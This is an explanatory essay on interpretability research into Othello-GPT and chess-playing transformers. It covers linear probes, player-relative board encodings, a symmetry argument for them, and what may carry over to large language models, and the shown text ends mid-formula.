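# Should large language models represent the world in the formats found in toy models such as Othello-GPT?

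## Othello-GPT and the three parts of a representational format

Othello-GPT is a small neural network that predicts moves in the board game Othello. Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained it on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or any picture of the board, in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). They could recover the positions of the discs from the network's internal activations with high accuracy. Othello-GPT has since become a common test case in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks.

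Othello-GPT interests researchers beyond board games because large language models also learn by predicting the next item in a sequence. Researchers would like to know how these models encode the situation a text describes, such as where a character is or who now owns the car. A model's *representational format* is how it encodes a fact, as distinct from whether it encodes it. Two models can encode the same fact in different formats, as two maps can mark the same town in different coordinates. Researchers have worked out Othello-GPT's format in unusual detail. It is much less clear whether the same format should appear in a web-trained language model, which is pretrained on broad text from the internet rather than on a single synthetic task.

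### The game and the training task

Othello is a game for two players, black and white, on an eight-by-eight board, with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Play begins with two discs of each colour on the four central squares, and black moves first. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reduces the rules to three conditions on a legal move. The square must be empty, the new disc must flank the opponent, and it must be the player's turn. A new disc flanks the opponent when an unbroken line of opposing discs (horizontal, vertical or diagonal) lies between it and another disc of the player's colour. After the move, every flanked disc flips to the mover's colour. If black opens on E3, for instance, the white disc on E4 lies between the new disc and the black one on E5, so it turns black. Turns alternate unless one side has no flanking move and has to pass.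 The game ends when neither player can move, after 60 moves at most.

Whether a square is occupied is much easier to recover from a list of moves than the colour of its disc. A filled square never empties, so outside the centre a square is occupied exactly when its name appears in the list. A disc's colour can change many times, and one move can flip discs along several lines at once, some of them far from the square just played. To find the colour of E4 at move 40, a person would replay the game from the start. Othello-GPT cannot update a board move by move in that way because it has only eight layers for up to 60 moves.

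The network receives a game as a sequence of tokens, as a language model receives a sentence. Tokens are the units into which a language model's designers divide text. In next-token prediction, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token given the tokens so far. Training adjusts the model's weights so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Li and colleagues used 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. A token such as E3 names the square but not the disc's colour. They trained the main version of the model on 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves. Because the moves are random, strategy doesn't help predict them, and the best possible prediction divides all its probability among the legal moves.

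The model came close to that. On games outside the training set, its top prediction was illegal in 0.01% of cases, against 93.29% for the same network before training. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues also trained a model on data without any games that open on C5, a quarter of the game tree, and its error on normal games was still only 0.02%. Another version, trained on roughly 112,000 championship games between human players, had an error of 5.17%. Counting only the top prediction somewhat understates the error, though. Cao and colleagues found that the total probability the synthetic-game model gives to illegal moves stays low for most of the game but climbs to 7.1% by move 58.

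### Reading the board from the activations

Othello-GPT is a transformer, the architecture on which most large language models rest. For each token position it maintains a vector of 512 numbers, the *residual stream*, which every layer reads from and adds to. The vector starts out as an embedding of the token at that position. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier positions, and a small feedforward network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) processes the result. Writing $x_t^l$ for the vector at position $t$ on entering layer $l$:

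$$x_t^{l+1} = x_t^l + \text{attention output} + \text{MLP output}$$

A final linear map turns the last of these vectors into a score for each of the 60 moves. If the model computes the board and uses it to choose a move, that information has to pass through the residual stream, so researchers look for it there.

Researchers look for these representations with *probes*, which are classifiers or regressions trained to predict some property from a model's activations while the model itself stays frozen. A *linear probe* computes one weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer and picks the highest, $\mathrm{softmax}(Wx)$; for a square that may be black, white or empty, $W$ has three rows of 512 weights. A nonlinear probe adds a layer of simple nonlinear units, $\mathrm{softmax}(W_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_2x))$, and can combine activations in ways that no weighted sum can. This extra power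 is also a drawback, because a strong probe may itself compute the property that the experimenter wants to attribute to the model. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda gives the extreme case of a probe that extracts the list of moves and then computes the board from scratch.

Li and colleagues trained linear and nonlinear probes to label each square black, white or empty. The linear probes' error rate never fell below 20%, only modestly better than the rate of about 27% for linear probes on an untrained network with random weights. The nonlinear probes had an error rate of 11.3% after the first layer and 1.7% after the seventh. On the random network their error rate stayed above 25%, so the power of the probes alone does not explain their accuracy on the trained one. The paper drew the natural conclusion that the model encodes the board in an essentially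 nonlinear way.

A probe's success does not show whether the model uses the information the probe found. An *intervention* tests this by changing the activations during a run and checking whether the output changes as it should. Li and colleagues picked one disc, adjusted the residual stream by gradient descent until the probe classified the disc as the opposite colour, and let the model finish its prediction. They then compared the model's top moves with the legal moves on the edited board, counting as errors both the illegal moves it included and the legal ones it missed. The model averaged 0.12 errors per case, against 2.68 without the intervention. On boards that no legal game can reach, and which therefore never occurred in training, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59. This second result is hard to explain if the model only stores statistics about familiar move sequences.

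### From black and white to mine and theirs

Nanda overturned the nonlinear reading after studying the released model. He noticed neurons that became active on every other move. One neuron in layer 5 responded to a white disc on D1 together with a black one on E2 on odd moves, and to the reverse colours on even moves. Black moves on odd turns and white on even ones until somebody passes, so the neuron was consistently tracking which disc belonged to the current player and which to the opponent, rather than their colours. Linear probes that he trained only on odd moves were almost perfect, as were probes trained only on even moves, and the two learned directions were nearly each other's negatives.

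A linear probe for colour fails on such a model because colour is the product of two other variables. Let $c$ be $+1$ for a black disc and $-1$ for a white one, and let $t$ be $+1$ when black is to move and $-1$ when white is. Then $m = ct$ is $+1$ if the disc belongs to the player about to move and $-1$ if it belongs to the opponent. If the activations contain $m$ along some direction, a probe has to compute $c = mt$ to recover the colour, and no weighted sum of $m$ and $t$ equals their product. A nonlinear probe can compute the product, and Nanda suspected that the probes of the original study had learned to do so.

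The full test followed in a paper. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, kept the model and the linear probe and changed the labels from black, white and empty to mine, theirs and empty. Their accuracies, in per cent, run as follows across the layers:

| Residual stream | Black/white/empty, linear probe | Black/white/empty, nonlinear probe | Mine/theirs/empty, linear probe |
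|---|---|---|---|
| $x^0$ | 62.2 | 63.4 | 90.9 |
| $x^1$ | 74.8 | 88.6 | 94.8 |
| $x^2$ | 74.9 | 93.3 | 97.2 |
| $x^3$ | 75.0 | 96.3 | 98.3 |
| $x^4$ | 75.0 | 97.5 | 99.0 |
| $x^5$ | 74.9 | 98.3 | 99.4 |
| $x^6$ | 74.8 | 98.7 | 99.6 |
| $x^7$ | 74.4 | 98.3 | 99.5 |

The figures in the first row probably come from different points in the model. Before the first layer, the residual stream holds little beyond the latest move and its position in the game, and the same paper reports that a probe at that point can tell empty squares from occupied ones only 76.8% of the time. A probe that gets all three labels right 90.9% of the time must tell empty from occupied at least that often, so the 90.9 almost certainly belongs after the first layer, and the rest of its column should also shift by one. Mine/theirs probes still outperform black/white probes after this correction. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu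 (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own eight-layer model and measured 75.7% for black/white and 90.8% for mine/theirs after the first layer, and 74.9% and 99.5% after the last.

According to Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, the 75% deserves very little credit, because a probe score is meaningful only in comparison with what simple facts about the input already predict. Garg trained baseline classifiers on a summary of the moves that recorded whether anyone had played on the square, which player did, and how long ago, but left out flipping. The best of them labelled squares black, white or empty with 80% accuracy, while the linear black/white probe on Othello-GPT scored 74%. With mine/theirs labels, the corresponding baseline was 81% and the linear probe reached 99%. Garg trained on fewer positions than the earlier studies did, so these probe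 scores are, if anything, too low. The linear evidence that Othello-GPT works out the flips therefore rests entirely on the mine/theirs labels.

Nanda and colleagues also simplified the interventions. The original study used gradient descent through a nonlinear probe, whereas they added a multiple of a single probe direction to the residual stream at each layer, $x' = x + \alpha w$, where $w$ is the direction for, say, "mine" on the chosen square. After such an edit, the model's top moves differed from the legal moves on the edited board by 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 without intervention. Erasing a disc by adding the "empty" direction left 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73. Vector addition worked about as well as gradient descent, which is good evidence that the directions correspond to something the later layers use.

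An edit of this kind tests one use of the board, the choice of legal moves. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tests whether Othello models also use the board when they learn new tasks. Nearly all the moves the models produced after pretraining were legal. But when they were trained further on small datasets with new, randomly generated outputs, they did not generalise in a way that treated positions with the same board alike. A board representation that a model uses to predict moves is therefore not necessarily available for every other task.

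### Frame of reference, geometry and coverage

The dispute over linear and nonlinear probes depended on two properties of the code that are easy to confuse. This section separates them and adds a third, which the accuracy tables don't show because they average over squares and moves. A *feature* here is a property of the input that the model encodes in its activations.

The **frame of reference** is what a feature's values are defined relative to. An *absolute encoding* labels each disc by its colour, whoever is to move. A *player-relative encoding* labels it as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"). Take a disc that black captures with the opening move. In the absolute frame, it is black until white captures it. In the relative frame, it is "theirs" while white is choosing a reply and becomes "mine" on black's next turn if white hasn't captured it,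 even though its colour is the same. Othello-GPT uses the relative frame. Probes find it in the model's internal vectors, and Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that attend only to the moves of the player about to move, and others that attend only to the opponent's. The usual explanation is that one network has to predict the moves of both sides.

**Geometry** is the shape of the code in activation space. In a *linear representation*, each feature corresponds to a direction, so a weighted sum of activations reads it out. Othello-GPT's board representation is linear when the squares are labeled relative to the player whose turn it is. Whether a representation looks linear thus depends on the choice of labels, and a failed linear probe may mean only that the experimenter chose the wrong ones. Linear probes for 64 squares with three labels each yield 192 directions. *Tensor Product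 Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) showed that these directions are built from parts shared across squares. Its probe learns one vector for each square and one for each label, and scores each square-label pair using a matrix computed from the activations. This probe matches the linear probes' 99% accuracy with 57.5% of the parameters, and the directions of separately trained linear probes can be recovered from its weights. A plot of the square vectors shows the rows and columns of the board.

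The last part is **coverage**, which is how much of the true world state a model encodes and at which token positions. *World state* here means the facts that hold at a given point in the sequence, which in Othello are the contents of all 64 squares after each move. For most of the game, Othello-GPT has almost complete coverage. At every move, it encodes afresh both the squares that affect which moves are legal and the squares that currently don't. Nanda and colleagues found that it also has directions for some facts that a board diagram leaves out, such as whether a disc has just flipped.

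The board representation becomes less complete late in the game. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer in which the probes first get all 64 squares right with the layer in which the model's top moves first match the legal ones. Early in the game, the board generally comes first. From about move 30, the legal moves sometimes emerge in an earlier layer than the board. This becomes more common as the board fills up, as do positions in which no layer yields a fully correct board. Late in the game, most of the few remaining empty squares are legal moves, so a cruder rule may be enough. Nanda and colleagues do not settle whether the model leaves the board unfinished because a shortcut suffices, or developed the shortcut because the late board is too hard to compute. The model still uses the board late in the game, since interventions after move 30 reduced the errors from 1.99 to 0.11.

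The gap between encoding and use can be even wider. Hazineh and colleagues found that a linear probe could read the board from a single-layer model they trained about as well as from the first layer of a deep model. But editing the encoded board did not change the single-layer model's predictions as expected, a difference that high probe accuracy alone would have hidden. A four-layer model with one attention head per layer behaved like the full-sized one.

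### What might carry over

Li and colleagues ended their paper by asking whether anything similar would turn up in models of natural language. Nanda and colleagues expected their findings about linear probes to generalise to larger language models. Nanda had been more guarded in an earlier write-up, because Othello has one correct world state that is sufficient for the task, and text rarely has an equivalent. Also, Othello-GPT probably has more capacity than its task requires, whereas a language model always has less. Representing the board with two directions per square takes up 128 of the residual stream's 512 dimensions, unless the model lets directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. He guessed that a language model would form a world model of this kind only where it reduces prediction error enough to justify the capacity it uses.

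Some of these parts may carry over to a web-trained language model without the others, because each may have a different cause. The player-relative frame may exist largely because Othello's two sides alternate under identical rules. The linear geometry may have a more general cause. Nanda and colleagues suggested that matrix multiplication makes linear features easy for each neuron to pick out, and language models also consist largely of matrix multiplications. Near-complete coverage may depend on a small world in which almost every square eventually affects which moves can come next, whereas most facts in a novel or a news report don't constrain the next word in this way.

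## Why symmetric rules and shared weights favour a player-relative board

The usual explanation for the player-relative frame is that one network predicts the moves of both sides under identical rules. Hazineh and colleagues point out that these rules refer only to a player's own discs and the opponent's, which makes "mine" and "theirs" the natural labels. Nanda and colleagues give much the same reason in a footnote that begins "In hindsight". Both explanations came after the finding, so the finding doesn't test them. But we can state the argument exactly and check its consequences against the model's activations and weights.

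### The legal moves depend only on the relative board

Write the board as a list $b$ of 64 numbers, with $+1$ for a black disc, $-1$ for a white one and $0$ for an empty square. As before, $t$ is $+1$ when black is to move and $-1$ when white is. Let $L(b, t)$ be the set of legal moves. If every disc changes colour and the turn goes to the other player, the legal moves stay the same:

$$L(-b, -t) = L(b, t)$$

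Now multiply every entry of the board by $t$. The result, $tb$, is the relative board, with $+1$ for the discs of the player about to move and $-1$ for the opponent's. When black is to move, $tb$ is just $b$. When white is to move, $tb$ is $-b$, and the symmetry gives $L(b, -1) = L(-b, +1)$. In both cases

$$L(b, t) = L(tb, +1)$$

The right-hand side depends on colour and turn only through $tb$. A model can therefore work out the legal moves from the relative board alone, but with the absolute board it also needs information about whose turn it is.

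A strip of four squares is enough to show this. One middle square holds a black disc, the other holds a white disc, and the two end squares are empty.

| Colours on squares 1–4 | To move | Relative labels | Legal move |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty, white, black, empty | black | empty, theirs, mine, empty | square 1 |
| empty, white, black, empty | white | empty, mine, theirs, empty | square 4 |
| empty, black, white, empty | black | empty, mine, theirs, empty | square 4 |
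| empty, black, white, empty | white | empty, theirs, mine, empty | square 1 |

Each arrangement of colours appears twice with different legal moves, while each arrangement of relative labels appears twice with the same legal move. Let $m_2$ and $m_3$ be the relative labels of the two middle squares ($+1$ for mine, $-1$ for theirs). Whoever is to move, the score $m_3 - m_2$ is $+2$ when square 1 is legal and $-2$ when it isn't. If we use the colours $c_2$ and $c_3$ instead ($+1$ for black, $-1$ for white), the score has to be $c_3 - c_2$ when black is to move and $c_2 - c_3$ when white is.

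### One set of weights for both players

A transformer can't switch between one score for black's moves and another for white's from turn to turn, because it applies the same weight matrices at every token position. The map that turns the last residual vector into move scores is the same after black's tenth move as after white's. These fixed weights are enough if the vector contains the player-relative board, but if it contained only colours, the weights would have to change sign every turn.

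Nonlinear units offer a way round this, at a price. On the strip, a single ReLU unit, which outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise, can detect from relative labels that square 1 is legal: $\mathrm{ReLU}(m_3 - m_2 - 1)$. With colours the same job takes two units, one for each player:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(c_3 - c_2 + t - 2) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(c_2 - c_3 - t - 2)$$

The full board has 960 lines that can make a move legal, counting every straight run from a playable square, over one or more opposing discs, to one of the player's own discs. An absolute code with a separate detector for each line would need 1,920 detectors, one per line for each colour, and each layer of Othello-GPT has 2,048 MLP neurons. An absolute board is therefore wasteful for this task but possible, though the comparison is rough because a network doesn't have to devote one neuron to each line.

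With player-relative labels, every untouched disc changes its label each turn. That would be a nuisance for a person updating a single board, but Othello-GPT has no finished board to carry forward. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024) explains why. If the board is complete after layer 6, a later position can first read it through attention in layer 7, by which point that position has a complete board of its own. The model can therefore use partial results from earlier positions, but not their finished boards. Since it has to build a new board at every position anyway, it can label the discs relative to whoever moves next.

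### Why black/white probes stop near 75%

If the activations contain relative labels, the colour of a disc is the product $c = mt$, and as noted in the previous section, no weighted sum of $m$ and $t$ equals this product. A linear probe can't even produce a score that always has the right sign. Suppose the probe computes $\alpha m + \beta t + \gamma$ and answers "black" when the result is positive. A disc is black when $m$ and $t$ are both $+1$ or both $-1$, and white when they differ, so the scores must be positive in the two black cases and negative in the two white ones. But the scores add up to $2\gamma$ in each pair of cases, so $\gamma$ would have to be both positive and negative, which is impossible.

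A linear rule could still get three of the four combinations right. Standard probe training doesn't lead there, however. It rewards well-calibrated probabilities, and if the four combinations are equally common, the best a linear probe can do is to give black and white a probability of one half each. On colour, then, such a probe is no better than a coin flip. Emptiness is easy by comparison. Nanda and colleagues could separate empty from occupied squares with 98.9% accuracy as soon as the first layer's attention heads had run. A linear black/white probe should therefore score about

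$$p + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - p)$$

where $p$ is the share of squares that are empty.

Li and colleagues give two incompatible figures for this share. Their main text lists 52.95% among the error rates, as the result of always guessing "empty", while a footnote gives the same guess an error of 47%. After $k$ moves there are $4 + k$ discs on the board, so over the first 59 moves of a full game an average of 30 of the 64 squares are empty, or 47%. The 53% must therefore be the share of occupied squares, which makes the expected accuracy $0.47 + 0.53/2$, or between 73% and 74%. If 53% were the share of empty squares, the expected accuracy would be between 76% and 77%.

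Either way, this is an approximation, because it assumes perfect detection of empty squares and no information about colour. The measured accuracies are slightly higher, at about 75% for the probes of Nanda and colleagues and of Hazineh and colleagues, and 77% to 80% for Li and colleagues' own linear probes. So the probes pick up a little information about colour. One likely source is that the player who has just moved has just captured something, and so tends to have more discs. After the opening move, for example, there are four black discs and one white. A probe that detects whose turn it is can use this imbalance without reading the colour of any particular disc. An overall accuracy of 75% requires the right colour on only 53% of occupied squares, and 80% requires it on about 62%.

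The trend across layers supports the same conclusion. The accuracy of Nanda and colleagues' black/white probes hardly changes after the first layer, while that of their mine/theirs probes keeps rising. If the model were gradually building up a linear code for colour, the black/white probes should also improve with depth.

### How the model works out whose disc it is

The model can determine whether a square is empty without reference to the players. First-layer attention heads copy information about which squares have been played to later positions in the move sequence. Nanda and colleagues compared what these heads write for each move with the probe's "empty" direction for the same square. The average cosine similarity was −0.862, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions. The "empty" direction therefore approximately represents that nobody has played on the square.

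Ownership depends on who made each move, which the alternating attention heads help track. When white is to move, a "mine" head attends to white's earlier moves, and one position later it attends to black's. It follows the same rule both times, attending to moves an odd number of positions back. This works because the latest move is always the opponent's (leaving passes aside), so the opponent's moves are 0, 2, 4 and so on positions back, and the player's own are 1, 3, 5 and so on.

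Attention is well suited to this rule. The weight that a head gives to an earlier position depends on the dot product of two vectors, one computed at the current position and one at the earlier position. If both vectors have a component that is $+1$ at odd positions and $-1$ at even ones, the product of these components is $+1$ when the positions are both odd or both even, and $-1$ otherwise. A head can therefore do the multiplication that a linear probe can't, and write the result into the residual stream. This is a simple way a head could apply the rule, and the trained weights may do it differently.

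Attention heads that specialise in one player's moves are common. In the eight-layer model of Hazineh and colleagues, 37.5% of the first layer's heads were "mine" heads and 25% were "theirs" heads. Nearly all heads in the third and fourth layers were one or the other, but only about a fifth were by the seventh. The early heads attended to moves from the whole game, and the later ones mostly to recent moves. A single-layer model also had both types. In the original model, Nanda and colleagues found that five of the eight first-layer heads attended only to one player's moves.

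Knowing who placed a disc gives only a first guess at who owns it, because discs flip. The relative frame also makes flips simpler to track. From the point of view of the player about to move, the latest move was the opponent's, so every disc it captured is now "theirs", whatever its colour. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) cites an example that Lin and colleagues found earlier. When A4 has just been played and B4 and C4 are occupied, a neuron in an early layer marks B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs". The rule is crude, because occupied squares next to A4 don't guarantee a capture, but it applies unchanged to both players.

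Singh and colleagues looked for such rules by training a decision tree for every neuron to predict its activation from the relative board, the latest move and the discs that had just flipped. Each tree applied at most four yes/no tests in a row. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Many of the rules describe lines that make a move legal. For instance, a neuron might respond when one square is empty, the next square on the diagonal is "theirs" and the one after that is "mine".

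Singh and colleagues tested whether these neurons do what the trees suggest. For each playable square, they chose two lines, either of which could make a move there legal, and switched off the neurons whose rules matched the first. They then compared positions where the first line made the move legal with positions where only the second did. For squares outside the central sixteen, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the positions that depended on the first line, against 0.76% of the others. The neurons therefore help predict moves along particular lines. But in most positions the move kept much more of its probability, so other parts of the model must contribute too.

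This study gave the trees only relative labels and did not test trees given colours for comparison, so its evidence about the frame is incomplete. Relative labels were sufficient for short rules that describe almost half the neurons in the layer. By the symmetry argument, colour-based rules for the same neurons would have to be longer, since each would have to cover black's and white's versions separately and include the turn.

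### Forced passes

The heads' odd-even rule works only if the players strictly alternate, and a forced pass can break that pattern. In the 60-token vocabulary that Li and colleagues describe, a pass has no token, so the same player has two moves in a row in the sequence. But the released model's vocabulary has 61 entries. If the extra entry marks a pass, the pass takes up its own position and the players still alternate.

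If passes leave no token, the model would have to work out from the board that a player had no legal move. Nanda and colleagues assigned "mine" and "theirs" by whether the position was odd or even, so a pass would reverse these labels until the next pass. Yet the probes match the labels almost perfectly, and the model's top prediction is hardly ever illegal. Either few positions come after an unmarked pass, or the model keeps an odd-even board throughout and corrects for passes somewhere else.

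### Whether the model also keeps an absolute board

A model could use a relative board to choose moves and also represent an absolute one. Singh and colleagues ran a test that seems to address this possibility. They trained a probe for each square at the end of layer 5, removed from the activations the two directions the probe used to separate its three labels, and trained a new probe on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%. They concluded that the model has only one representation of the board.

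The 33% is oddly low, however, because a probe that always answered "empty" would be right about 47% of the time. Nanda and colleagues reached 61.8% by guessing the most common state of each square at each point in the game. Removing two directions shouldn't hide how far the game has progressed, so a retrained probe ought to do at least that well. Guessing would score a third if the three labels counted equally, but Singh and colleagues do not explain the figure. The drop suggests that the relative board is concentrated in a few directions, though the exact size of the drop means little.

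This test also couldn't have detected an absolute board. A new linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" couldn't have used a stored colour, because the relative label is the product of colour and the turn, which a linear probe can't compute. The evidence against an absolute board comes from the black/white probes, which do little better than chance on colour.

This kind of evidence is harder to interpret in large language models. In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, Marks (2024) tested a suggestion by Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, that models which linearly encode two yes/no features often encode their *exclusive or* (XOR) too. The XOR is true when exactly one of the features is true. A disc's colour is an XOR, since the disc is white when exactly one of the statements "this disc is mine" and "black is to move" is true. If language models routinely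 encode XORs, a linear probe will succeed in both the black/white and mine/theirs frames, and we won't be able to tell from its success which frame the model uses.

Marks expected to refute the claim but ended up supporting it. He gave LLaMA-2-13B, an open language model from Meta, short statements about the locations of cities, together with their negations. Half began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:". Linear probes could classify almost perfectly whether exactly one of "the speaker is Alice" and "the statement is negated" was true, although the model has no obvious reason to compute this. The probes still worked after Marks shifted the activations so that the original and negated statements had the same average, which prevented a linear probe from detecting negation itself. He also repeated the experiment on a copy of the model with shuffled weights and concluded that chance patterns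 in a high-dimensional space did not explain the result.

It is less clear how general the effect is. In the discussion below the post, one reader reported more than 90% accuracy on the separate features in another model but at most 75% on their combination. Another commenter pointed out that a probe can get about 75% on an "exclusive or" just by computing a plain "or". In Marks's own data, the combination was also much weaker than the separate features. Negation and speaker lay along the first and third principal components (the directions in which activations vary most), and the combination became visible only from the sixth onwards.

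Othello-GPT is a counterexample to the strongest version of the claim. It linearly encodes who owns each disc, and the turn follows almost entirely from the position number, yet linear probes hardly recover colour. Lack of space can't be the reason, because the relative board uses two directions per square, and adding a third for colour would bring the total to 192 of the 512 dimensions. Marks's preferred explanation for his result may account for the difference. He suspects that probes piece the combination together from many features that a language model computes for other purposes and that happen to correlate with "Alice and negated". A model trained only to predict legal moves probably has far fewer such features.

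An accurate linear probe for an absolute or relative fact is therefore only weak evidence that a web-trained language model uses the corresponding frame. Comparing how strongly the model encodes each version helps, and intervening on each to see which changes the output helps more. Marks would normally say that a model linearly represents a feature only if it uses the feature's direction.

### What the argument requires

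The derivation assumes that the rules are the same for both roles. Chess meets this condition only if one also turns the board around, because white and black pawns advance in opposite directions. If the two roles follow different rules, the relative board alone does not determine what can happen next, and the model must also represent the role.

The role also has to change often. If black were always to move, $t$ would be constant, "mine" would mean "black", and no probe could distinguish the two frames. This is why Nanda's probes for black and white worked when he trained them on odd moves alone. If the role changed only rarely, a model could use the absolute frame, treat the reversals as exceptions, and still predict almost as well.

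Finally, the model must be able to infer the role with little computation. In Othello, the position number nearly always shows whose turn it is, even before the first layer runs, so the attention heads can sort moves into "mine" and "theirs" from the start. If the model needed several layers to compute whose turn it was, it would have to represent the board in some other form until then. In a dialogue, speakers take turns and the text usually marks who is speaking, but most of the facts they mention don't depend on the speaker.

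## What changes when the games in the training data change

In the symmetry argument, the player-relative frame follows from Othello's rules, so training on different games under the same rules should not change the frame, although it may change how much of the board the model encodes. Expert play also preserves the symmetry, since a good move for black is equally good for white when the colours of all the discs are swapped.

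### Human games and random games

Li and colleagues also probed the version of Othello-GPT that they trained on championship games, and it encodes less of the board than the random-game version. At the best layer, nonlinear probes mislabel 9.4% of squares for the championship model and 1.7% for the random-game model. If all these errors fall on occupied squares, which make up about 53% of all squares, the probes get the colour right on about 82% of discs for the championship model and 97% for the random-game model.

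The championship model's frame is harder to establish. Linear black/white probes mislabel at least 23.6% of its squares, so they get the colour right on only about 55% of the discs, while a nonlinear probe mostly gets it right. The relative frame produces the same pattern in the random-game model, but other nonlinear codes for colour could produce it too. Linear probes with mine/theirs labels would be a more direct test. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) reports that Nanda and colleagues had poor results when they tried their techniques on a model trained on human games. It gives no figures, and a poor score could mean either that the model uses a different frame or that it represents the board incompletely.

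The two training sets also differ in size by a factor of nearly 180, so it is hard to attribute the gap to human play. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) varied the number of games separately. It tested each model on new games of the kind it had trained on and counted how often its top prediction was illegal. With 20,000 training games, a GPT-2 model without prior training had an error rate of 17.7% on championship games and 26.8% on random ones. Training on the full championship set, about 113,000 games, reduced the error rate to 5.6%, while training on two million random games reduced it only to 10.4%. The ordering was the same for six other architectures. The random-game model's near-perfect legality in the original study therefore seems to come from its 20 million training games.

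However, a model that makes fewer illegal moves doesn't necessarily represent the board better. A model that imitates experts can put most of its probability on a few strong moves, which are legal. A model of random play has to spread its probability over every legal move, so a small error can make an illegal move its top prediction. Human games also cover fewer kinds of position. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, uses this narrower range to explain why an Othello model trained on championship games failed tests of whether its predictions were coherent across whole sequences, while one trained on random games passed. Championship games are also much scarcer, so the size of the training set may confound this comparison too.

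The training games affect what the model uses its encoded board for. Li and colleagues changed the encoded state of one square at a time and measured how much the probability of the model's top move fell. In the random-game model, the squares that mattered were almost always the ones that made the move legal. In the championship model, many other squares also mattered, which one would expect if it also predicts which legal move an expert would prefer.

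### A chess model trained on human games

Karvonen suspected that the human-game Othello model did badly because it had too little data. He switched to chess, where he could get about 120 times as many human games. He trained two models on 16 million games from Lichess, a public chess website. The models had 8 and 16 layers and the same 512-dimensional residual stream as Othello-GPT. They read each game as a string of characters in standard notation (such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3") and learned to predict the next character. The 8-layer model made legal moves 99.6% of the time and the 16-layer model 99.8%.

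Linear probes then classified each square as empty or as holding one of six piece types for either player, which makes 13 classes. The best probes were 99.1% accurate on the 8-layer model and 99.6% on the 16-layer one, compared with about 75% on networks with random weights. Models trained on human games can therefore form a nearly complete linear representation of the board, at least when there are enough games.

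Karvonen took the player-relative frame from the Othello work without testing whether it holds for chess, and trained one set of 64 probes on white's moves and another on black's. Like Nanda's odd-move probes, each set covers only one player's turns, so it would score equally well with colour labels or mine/theirs labels. A test would need probes that cover both players' turns, trained once with each kind of label.

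The answer isn't obvious, because pawns make chess less symmetric than Othello. A pawn on e4 that belongs to the player about to move can advance to e5 if it is white and to e3 if it is black, so the label "mine" isn't enough to determine where it can go. A model could mirror all the squares on black's turns, but it would then have to convert them back before writing a move.

Karvonen also tested whether the models use the board they encode. He chose a piece that the model was about to move and subtracted its direction from the activations to erase the piece from the encoded board. This edit raised the share of the 16-layer model's moves that were legal on the board without the piece from 40.5% to 92.0%. As a side effect, it made other pawns less distinct in the encoded board.

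Human games also contain information that random games lack. Strong and weak players make different moves in the same position, so an estimate of the players' skill helps to predict the next character. The 16-layer model represents this skill as well as the position on the board. Linear probes on the model distinguished players rated below 1550 on the Elo scale, the usual measure of chess strength, from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for probes on random weights. Adding a "skill" direction, the difference between the model's average activations in strong and weak players' games, raised its win rate against a weak setting of the chess engine Stockfish from 16.7% to 43.2% in games that began with 20 random moves.

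A later study, *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026), found a much weaker link between the board a model encodes and the moves it makes. Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 chess models on random, human and engine games, then had an adversary play white against them. The adversary made only legal moves and won if the model replied with an illegal one. It could provoke an illegal move from every model. One version of the adversary chose moves that led to positions where a linear probe misread the board. Against a model trained on 10 million random games, this version won 54.1% of games, while choosing moves at random won 67.3%, so the probe's mistakes were a poor guide to when the model would make an illegal move.

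One reason may be that Balogh and Jelasity probed the last layer. In Karvonen's 8-layer model, 85.5% of moves were legal on the edited board when he edited only layer 5, but 42.5% were when he edited only layer 8, barely more than with no edit. By the last layer, a model may no longer use the board even though a probe can still read it.

Dataset choice had a large effect in this study too. Against an opponent playing random moves, a model trained on 16 million human games made an illegal move in 10.7% of games, compared with 67.3% for the model trained on random games. But when Balogh and Jelasity trained another model on the same human games to give every legal move equal probability, the figure rose to 91.4%. Much of the first human-trained model's advantage probably comes from its prediction target, because it only has to find one plausible move rather than separate all legal moves from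 illegal ones.

### Two sets of rules in one model

Training on human games changes which positions a model sees, while the rules stay the same. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, changed the rules themselves. They define a game by a starting board, a rule for which moves are legal and a rule for how a move changes the board. Ordinary Othello, which they call Classic, is one such game, and they compare it with three others:

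- **NoMidFlip** keeps the starting board and the rule for legal moves, but a move flips only the two outermost discs in a flanked line. The result differs from Classic only when a player flanks at least three discs in one line.
- **DelFlank** starts with the discs spread out, allows any move next to one of the player's own discs, and removes flanked discs instead of flipping them.
- **Iago** is Classic with scrambled tokens, so the token for one square now stands for another.

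Chawla and colleagues trained eight-layer transformers of Othello-GPT's size on 20 million games of a single variant or on 20 million from each of two variants. No token told the mixed models which game they were seeing. Because some variants allow more moves than others, raw prediction errors aren't comparable, so the study used the score

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)}{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,U)}$$

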